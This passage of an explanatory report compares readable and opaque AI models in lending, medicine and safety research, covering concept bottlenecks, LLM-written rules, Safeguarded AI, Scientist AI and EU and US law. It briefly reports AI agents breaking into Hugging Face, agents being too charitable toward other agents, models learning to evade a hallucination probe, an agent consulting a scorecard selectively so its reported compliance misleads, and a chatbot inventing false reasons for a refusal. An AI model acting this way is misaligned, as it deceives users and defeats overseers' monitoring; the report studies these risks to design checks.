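These prompts always included the class name, so the experiment did not test concept bottlenecks, which must predict the class from the concepts alone. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran that test on the bird photographs. One existing method looks for each concept only in images of the class it was proposed for. Even with random words as concepts, this method nearly matched the ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. If "foot loud"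 is marked as present only in photographs of goldfinches, a model that learns to detect it is in effect learning to detect goldfinches.

Checking every concept in images of every class removed this shortcut, and accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts. De Santis and colleagues' own method, which takes its concepts from a trained network, did better with real concepts than with random words when each prediction used three to five. With ten or more, the difference largely disappeared.

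The number of concepts matters because, with enough of them, the last layer can recover the network's original features whatever the concepts are called. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and an ordinary last layer would calculate 4h₁ + 2h₂. Two meaningless concepts, "umbrella" and "Tuesday", have the scores h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. A last layer that calculates 3 × umbrella + Tuesday gets exactly 4h₁ + 2h₂. According to De Santis and colleagues, about half as many concepts as features can be enough to recover the features. The label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts for a network with 2,048 features, so the sparsity of its last layer was the main protection against such recovery.

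A different structure can reduce the problem but may not remove it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy so that each decision uses only a few. With random concepts, the model still classified 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while guessing would get 10 per cent.

### How good the machine's labels are

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine labels with expert ones and found that the machine labels varied widely in quality. For the bird concepts, a detector called Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (97 per cent of the concepts it marked were present) and a recall of 0.90 (it marked 90 per cent of the concepts that were present). For computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP's precision and recall were both about 0.3, possibly because these pictures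 were unlike its training data.

These errors often did not show in the final predictions. On the coloured shapes, the predictions of a label-free bottleneck had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, almost as high as the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on expert labels. But its concepts had an average AUC of only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck trained on expert labels. Guessing should give about 0.5, so the lower figure suggests an unusual calculation, and the comparison between the models is more reliable than the number itself.

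Every model in this comparison used the same list of concepts, written by people, so the poor results came from scoring the concepts, not from naming them. Language models seem to be better at naming. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), people rated GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet above ones taken from WordNet and Wikipedia. Debole and colleagues used labelling models that were small by current standards, and they think larger ones might do better. For now, whether a machine's labels are good enough depends on the images, and a user can find out only by comparing some of those labels with a person's.

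### Atlas, the concept library behind Steerling-8B

Guide Labs faced the same labelling problem with far more data. Its Atlas system had to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text, divided into about 11 billion chunks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes three stages that each depend on opaque models.

In the first stage, Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion weights, wrote tags for 44 million sample chunks, producing about 14 million distinct tags. In the second stage, an embedding model turned every tag into a list of numbers so that tags with similar meanings would be close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was. About 17,000 groups failed, and Mistral-Small named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. In the third stage, Guide Labs trained a smaller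 network on 2.3 million of the sample chunks and used it to label the full training text.

Mistral-Small wrote the tags, judged the groups and named them, so if it confused two legal ideas, the error could pass through every step. Participants in the human study of the names were not asked to check labels on individual chunks.

Guide Labs checked such labels separately, mostly by having a language model rate each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the named concepts 3.50, and the smaller network's labels on held-out text 2.94. People who rated samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model did. Steerling's concept layer learned from the smaller network's labels, the lowest-rated set, so a low concept loss means that the layer matches those labels, not necessarily a human reader's judgment.

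At one chunk per second, reading all the labels would take a person about 350 years. But a lawyer who cares about "tenant–landlord law" could read 300 random chunks with that label to estimate how often it is right, then do the same for passages where Steerling itself activates the concept.

### A readable last step on unreadable features

The middle column of the accuracy table gives results for a readable last layer that uses features nobody can read. A user could see that feature 412 added 0.8 to the score for "goldfinch" but would not know what feature 412 was. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to replacing a network's last layer with a decision tree. The tree is easier to read and edit, but most of the network is still a black box.

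Naming the features can hide this problem without solving it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined what concept scores respond to in the bird photographs. They cite an experiment that deleted the part of the image a concept refers to, such as the beak for "curved beak". The scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the picture.

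Human labels do not prevent this. In the bird data, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a photograph has labels for the bird's tail even when the tail is out of view. These labels match what an annotator recorded for the individual photograph only about 82 per cent of the time. A network can therefore do well in training by recognising the species from any clue and reporting its usual features.

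Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could identify bird species from the concept scores. It identified 72 per cent of species when the network producing the scores saw the whole image, but only 43 per cent when each score was based on a small patch. The second figure is close to the 37.5 per cent possible from the annotators' own records of each photograph. Small patches only partly solved the problem, because the network still used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings and tail.

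A birdwatcher who corrects the "black wings" score after looking at the wings may be changing a number that the last layer has learned to use as general evidence about the species. She can still calculate how the correction changes the prediction, but she has to trust that the score measures the feature it is named after.

### Language models as authors

An opaque model can also write the readable one and then play no part in its predictions. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, present a system of this kind called CLIPPER. It shows a language model up to 100 training cases and asks for one rule, such as a test for high income, written as a short Python function. Ordinary software then applies the rule to all the training data and gives it the weight

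$$\alpha=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{q},$$

where p is the total weight of the cases that match the rule and have the outcome, and q is the total weight of those that match but do not. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If p is 0.12 and q is 0.03, the rule's weight is about 0.69. The software then gives more weight to the cases that the rules so far get wrong and asks for another rule. The final prediction depends on the sum of the weights of the rules that match, plus a starting value. The language model therefore proposes the rules, but the data determine how much each one counts.

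On seven tabular data sets with 1,200 training cases each, CLIPPER misclassified 22.5 per cent of test cases. SLIPPER, a conventional algorithm from 1999 that CLIPPER builds on, misclassified 23.4 per cent when it was also limited to 100 cases per rule. But SLIPPER can use all the data, and when it did so with 2,000 training cases, it misclassified 21.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for CLIPPER with its basic tools. When CLIPPER was also given the best single test for each column from SLIPPER's search, it did better than SLIPPER at eight of nine training sizes.

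Some of CLIPPER's advantage comes from what the language model learned beforehand. Replacing the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes raised CLIPPER's error from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. Its advantage was larger on text, where conventional rule learners have few features to use. After 200 examples, it sorted bank customers' messages into five types with an error of 8.0 per cent.

In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 tools for growing, pruning and testing decision trees. Each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost about 30 cents. The trees beat carefully tuned conventional ones on 16 of 17 small data sets from TabArena and were 0.1 per cent worse on the other. Opaque methods were still better on most data sets. For credit risk, the conventional tree had an AUC of 0.700, GPT-5's tree 0.717 and XGBoost 0.788.

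*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight hospital tasks, checklists written by language models had an average AUC 0.03 higher than FasterRisk's scorecards and 0.05 higher than scorecards from Ustun and Rudin's method. The checklists are also simpler than the scorecards, because every item counts for one point.

### Checking a model without trusting its author

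A bank can check one of these trees without knowing how GPT-5 produced it. It can measure the tree's accuracy on records that GPT-5 never saw, trace any applicant's path and work out the effect of an edit. It can also test whether the tree meets a specific requirement, because software can examine every leaf and find any exception. When Yakushev and colleagues asked for trees in which risk only rises or only falls as certain features increase, the trees met this requirement in every case tested on three data sets and in about 199 of 200 cases on the fourth.

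The LessWrong post had proposed the same division of labour, suggesting that people may not need to understand the system that writes a program if they fully understand the program. Kumar and colleagues mention a recent example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. While investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching rules for classifying messages. They could have asked the agents to classify the messages directly, but METR had noticed that agents could be too charitable about other agents' behaviour. That bias can also affect the rules an agent writes, but researchers can read the rules themselves.

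These checks can miss some errors. A language model may have seen a public data set in training, which would make its test results look too good. Yakushev and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the training data while leaving the description intact. The tree then did little better than guessing, so GPT-5 was probably not relying on memory. Wrong descriptions of the data could also mislead GPT-5.

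A more serious problem arises when a rule cannot be tested on the training data. In one experiment, the researchers withheld the glucose readings in a diabetes data set and told GPT-5 only that glucose would be available later. The resulting tree used glucose about as well as one built with the readings. But a hospital in the same position would have no records to check the glucose threshold against, so it would have to trust GPT-5 or ask a doctor.

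Length also limits how much of a model a person can review. CLIPPER's rule sets had a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the setting. At the three minutes per term that doctors spent on the intensive care model, 14 rules would take about 42 minutes to review. An earlier system, FeatLLM, usually wrote 200 rules per class, which would take ten hours per class. Programs can be even harder to review because their parts can interact, so a reader cannot always consider them one at a time. Thirty yes-or-no tests, for example, allow more than a billion combinations of answers.

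Testing does not fully make up for this. If a branch of the program affects one applicant in 100,000, a test on 10,000 applicants has a 90 per cent chance of never running it. A reader would probably notice such a branch among ten rules but not in 5,000 lines of code. The bank could use another language model to review the code, but then it would be relying on an opaque model again.

Model authors also tend to produce less readable models when free to do so. When Yakushev and colleagues let GPT-5 use any standard method instead of a single tree, it combined many models, which cut its typical error in predicting aerofoil noise from 2.96 to 1.62 decibels. They also had GPT-5 build trees that correct TabPFN's predictions, which improved accuracy in most cases. A person can read the correction, but TabPFN still produces most of the prediction.

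### Chatbots that explain and edit

Suppose the applicant with 35 points asks the bank's chatbot why it refused her. The chatbot could correctly say that without the missed payment she would have had 50 points and qualified. It could also say that her income was too low, which is plausible but false because the card has no item for income alone. The explanation is then post-hoc, even though the model is readable.

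But anyone can check this explanation against the card, which they could not do with an explanation of a neural network. The bank could also have ordinary software calculate the points and find every change that would reverse the decision, so that the chatbot only has to put the results into words. A second program could then check the numbers in the chatbot's reply against the calculation.

There is little direct evidence on how often chatbots misdescribe readable models to users. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) includes a related test. A coding agent designs new kinds of model and tries to make them both accurate and readable. Readability is measured by whether a language model can answer numerical questions about a fitted model from its printed description. The test could show which formats chatbots misread, but it is used to grade the models rather than the chatbot. A format that suits a language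 model may not suit a loan officer, and a chatbot that answers set questions correctly might still invent a reason in conversation.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that a language model's corrections to a concept bottleneck slightly lowered accuracy in one setting and raised it in another. In the first, an artificial task about robots, accuracy was 84.5 per cent without corrections. Correcting up to one uncertain concept per robot raised it to 91.8 per cent when the corrections were perfect and 88.6 per cent when they came from an expert, but lowered it to 83.9 per cent when they came from a language model. In the other setting, the language model's corrections raised accuracy from 77.6 to 80.5 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for perfect ones. A bank that lets a language model make corrections should therefore record who or what made each change.

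### Agents that decide when to use the card

A bank might instead let an AI agent handle applications and give it the scorecard as a tool. The agent would then decide whether to consult the scorecard, what to enter and whether to accept the result.

Suppose the agent consults the card for 600 of 1,000 applications and follows it for 570. The bank could truthfully report that its agent follows the card in 95 per cent of the cases where it consults it, although the agent followed the card in only 57 per cent of all applications. Even perfect agreement would prove little if the agent consulted the card only when it expected to agree with it. No published experiment seems to have measured how agents choose when to consult a readable model and whether to follow it.

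A calculator can also go wrong because it is given the wrong values. Kumar and colleagues used CLIPPER to write rules that extract values for medical calculators from patients' notes. The best rules extracted 91.4 per cent of the values correctly. If errors were independent, a calculator that needs five values would receive all five correctly only about 64 per cent of the time (0.914⁵), although its arithmetic would always be correct. The rules are readable, so a hospital can see why they missed a value. A language model that extracted the values directly might make fewer errors, but they would be harder to trace.

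### When the guarantees survive

One test of how much of a readable model's guarantee remains is what would change if someone switched off the opaque part. If a language model wrote a bank's scorecard, switching off the language model would leave every applicant's score the same, and the bank could still edit the card with a known effect. The guarantee survives in full, provided the card is short enough to read. Switching off a chatbot that explains the card would not change any decision either, but the bank cannot guarantee that the chatbot has told applicants the true reasons.

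A label-free bottleneck no longer needs GPT-3 to make predictions, but it still needs the network that calculates its concept scores. The bottleneck's guarantee covers only the last step, and Steerling's covers even less because part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. Checking concept scores against images or passages can make them more trustworthy, but only for the concepts and kinds of input checked.

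When an AI agent is in charge of lending decisions, a bank's scorecard may be flawless and still have little effect on who gets a loan. The scorecard then mainly makes the agent's decisions look more transparent than they are. The bank can prevent this by having ordinary software apply the scorecard to every application and record each time anyone overrules it, though the values entered would still need checking.

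## Proposals and laws that would keep the two apart

Two research programmes propose separate roles for readable and opaque parts in AI systems much more powerful than a bank's lending agent. In both, opaque networks perform most of the tasks, and people read the parts that are meant to constrain those networks. Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of model to companies and regulated what those companies must be able to explain.

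### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Opaque AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as harm. Developers would train a neural network to run the grid, and AI models would search for a proof that the network meets the specification. A small, formally verified program would then check the proof.

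The proof would have to cover every starting condition C in a possibly infinite family I of plausible ones:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid C)\le p\quad\text{for every }C\in I.$$

Ordinary testing cannot establish this, because testers can try only a limited number of cases.

One kind of proof relies on a *certificate*, a function V that assigns a number to each state of the grid. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 whenever there is a blackout, and starts at 0.01. Suppose also that its expected value never rises from one step to the next while the network is in control. The chance of ever having a blackout is then at most 1 per cent, since a higher chance would push V's average above 0.01. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that a neural network can learn such a function, and that checking it takes far less work than finding it.

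People have to read the world model and the specification, because the guarantee depends on both, but they don't have to understand the network that runs the grid or the one that found the certificate. If the world model treats power-line failures as independent when a heatwave can cause dozens at once, the proof will be valid but the real risk could be far above 1 per cent.

ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand because ordinary frontier models would probably soon gain the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second phase of trials in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks a timely international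 agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

By late 2026, the programme had produced components and preliminary models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some finished and others still active, meant to define a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA was also inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. One precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks in tests, including on a manned helicopter. Software is an easier place to start than a grid because engineers can inspect the exact code they are modelling.

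### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. His original design separated a world model, which proposes theories to explain data, from an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea around a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates how probable a statement is and has no goals of its own. Any planning or action happens in separate code that people can audit.

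Before training, another part of the system would rewrite the source material to distinguish claims from facts. If an advertisement says that a loan is safe, the data would record that the lender made this claim, not that the loan is safe. The Predictor then learns to approximate

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where P₀ is the probability it would assign before seeing any data, D_n is the rewritten data, x is the context and y is the statement in question.

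The Predictor can answer directly or use a second network, the Explainer, to suggest statements that might help. Suppose a bank asks whether an applicant will default, and the Explainer suggests "her employer will close this year". In a simplified version of the calculation, the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 10 per cent. It puts her risk of default at 50 per cent if the employer closes and 5 per cent if not, so her overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent. The loan officer can read the statement and check the arithmetic, but all three starting estimates come from an opaque network, as the concept estimates do in a concept bottleneck.

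The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. The system compares the log-odds of harm if it answers with the log-odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the difference is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar use for AI agents, in which the Predictor forecasts the consequences of an action such as installing a software patch. *AI Safety* also recommends combining these forecasts with independent checks.

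The argument that the Predictor is safe does not depend on anyone interpreting the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors should be rare and that training would not directly favour them, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Given assumptions about their rarity and how training behaves, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound does not cover ordinary prediction errors or deliberate misuse.

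Much of Scientist AI remained unbuilt in late 2026. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for separating claims from facts but do not give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail for existing models, so the first version would monitor opaque systems rather than replace them.

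### Whether general ability can be readable at all

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should be able to understand the neural networks they build. Developers can train a system only on situations they can reproduce or simulate, and it may behave differently in others. Filan therefore wants them to find out before release whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. This requires *mechanistic* transparency, an account of how the network calculates its output. The tools that produce this account should not be opaque models, or developers would have to trust those instead.

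Ideally, developers would also train networks to be easier to understand. Filan expects this to reduce performance only slightly, partly because many different models can perform about equally well. Critics reply that it could take too much human effort. Probably nobody can explain, down to the individual logic gates, how a laptop loads a web page, even though people designed every part. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are expensive, which supports this objection. Filan acknowledges that mechanistic transparency may prove impossible, but thinks too few people have tried for anyone to know how hard it is.

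John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes that systems based on logic or probability are inherently easier to read. A diagram might show that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would make the diagram look less readable but leave its calculations unchanged. For Wentworth, interpretability means working out what a system's internal variables correspond to in the world, which a name on a diagram does not establish. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had earlier questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

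This is a good argument against trusting labels on variables that a system has learned itself. The image classifiers that worked nearly as well with random words as their concepts are a practical example. The argument is weaker against the bank's scorecard, where "missed payment" refers to an entry in the bank's records, so the applicant knows which fact to check and can dispute it.

Structure can also make a system easier to understand. Someone who knows that a system applies the rules of probability to a network of causes already understands its method, even if the variables have no names. Five unnamed variables are also much easier to investigate than 5,000, but being smaller helps little if one system has a trillion unnamed parts and the other has a quadrillion.

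A general-purpose system also needs a vast number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black. People can write these by hand, as the Cyc project has tried to do for decades, or a program can learn them from data and store them in a form that people have to interpret. Reading a million statements in a readable world model once, at three minutes each, would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A billion statements would take 25,000 working years, not including the time needed to consider how they interact.

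Large readable models do exist, though. A team can understand an epidemic simulator or a game engine even if no single person knows all of it, because its designers divided it into parts with clear purposes. Safeguarded AI relies on this kind of organisation and limits each world model to what matters for one task. That makes a readable model of a grid plausible, but it doesn't show that a model as broad as a chatbot could be readable.

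### Choosing what an opaque model learns

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using them to control what opaque models learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The model would normally learn both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much each training update affects each labelled feature:

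$$\text{effect}_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t).$$

Here T is the number of tokens, z_{i,t} is the strength of feature i at token t, d_i is the feature's direction, and g_t is the gradient, which measures how changing the activations would affect the training loss. If a feature has strength 2 and the inner product of its direction and the gradient is 0.3, its effect at that token is 0.6. Developers could then keep the changes related to mathematics and reject those related to pirates.

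Deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem. In one experiment, it trained a model to hallucinate less, with rewards based on the output of a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. A model can learn to evade such a probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

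Goodfire acknowledges that its current methods mostly work for simple behaviours and that the meaning of a feature can drift during training. Developers who use an interpretability tool to shape a model also need an independent way to test the result. Goodfire suggests reserving some interpretability methods for testing, but these could miss the same problems as the methods used to shape the model. Shaping models with interpretability tools might give developers more precise control than ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model would still be opaque, and users would not gain any new part they could edit.

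### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The Act does not require high-risk systems to be interpretable by design.

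Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, recognise the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A readable model may make oversight easier but does not guarantee that it is effective. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people who could see a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting its largest errors.

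Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. There are some exceptions, such as when other EU law already gives her this right. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank that uses a scorecard could give her the full calculation, while one that uses a random forest could offer a post-hoc explanation. The article does not specify how faithful that explanation has to be.

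The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. None of these duties requires that anyone be able to follow how the model produces an answer.

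A bank cannot avoid the high-risk rules by using a general-purpose chatbot to assess applicants. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of a provider. The bank would then have to meet Articles 13 and 14 with a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply information, but not if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Some banks may therefore find a scorecard cheaper, even though the Act does not require one.

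The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The original text applied the high-risk duties that cover credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as 2 December 2027. Lenders would therefore need to check the amended text before relying on the original date.

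### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can request them. Telling her only that her score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

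The commentary suggests ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. Suppose one applicant in five has missed a payment, so the bank's 15-point deduction averages 3 points across all applicants. If one in four has high debts, the 20-point deduction for them averages 5. The refused applicant is then 12 points below average for the missed payment and 15 below for her debts, so the bank lists debts first. These differences are also her SHAP values.

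For an opaque model, different explanation methods can rank the factors differently, so the lender may not know whether its list of reasons is accurate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars published in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms, and that they cannot simply pick the closest item from a sample form if it does not reflect the real reason.

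In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check whether a circular is still in effect before citing it. Withdrawing a circular does not remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. But neither requires a readable model, so a lender can use an opaque one if it can identify the real reasons for each refusal.

### Requiring readable models where they perform equally well

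A stricter law could regulate the choice of model directly. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's suggestion that legislators require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Rudin proposed a similar rule in 2019 for certain high-stakes decisions.

Kayser-Bril thinks the main obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. This is a bigger problem for companies that sell models than for a bank that builds its own. A vendor can still sell a simple model by keeping it secret, as Rudin suspects of COMPAS, but then the people it scores cannot read it. A legal duty might create a different market, where lenders pay specialists to find, test and maintain good scorecards that anyone may read.

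Proving that two models perform equally well is also difficult. Suppose a bank tests a scorecard and an opaque model on the same 10,000 applications, including 1,000 defaults, and measures an AUC of 0.80 for both. If the errors in the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.004. The bank can be 95 per cent confident only that the scorecard's true AUC is no more than about 0.007 below the opaque model's. If the models really are equal, the bank would need about 40,000 applications for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap of 0.005.

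The law would therefore have to specify how large a loss is acceptable and who has to prove what. Lenders with little data could nearly always keep their opaque models if a regulator had to prove that the card was just as good, but they would nearly always have to use a card if they had to prove that the opaque model was better. Putting the burden on lenders seems fairer to applicants, since a lender that cannot demonstrate a benefit from opacity has little reason to impose it on them. But it could force a lender to give up a small, real improvement that it has too little data to prove.

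A lender that prefers its opaque model could also influence the comparison in its favor by testing the model against a plain logistic regression instead of a well-tuned EBM. Or it could define the task so broadly that no readable model qualifies, for example by including the interpretation of applicants' letters. A regulator could respond by requiring a separate comparison for each part of the decision, so that a language model might read the letters while a scorecard handles debts and missed payments.

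Rudin also proposed a weaker rule under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would make a poorly built alternative easier to spot, and no one would have to prove that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. If a lender reported an AUC of 0.74 for its scorecard while other lenders' scorecards achieved 0.80 with similar borrowers, a regulator could ask it to build a better one.
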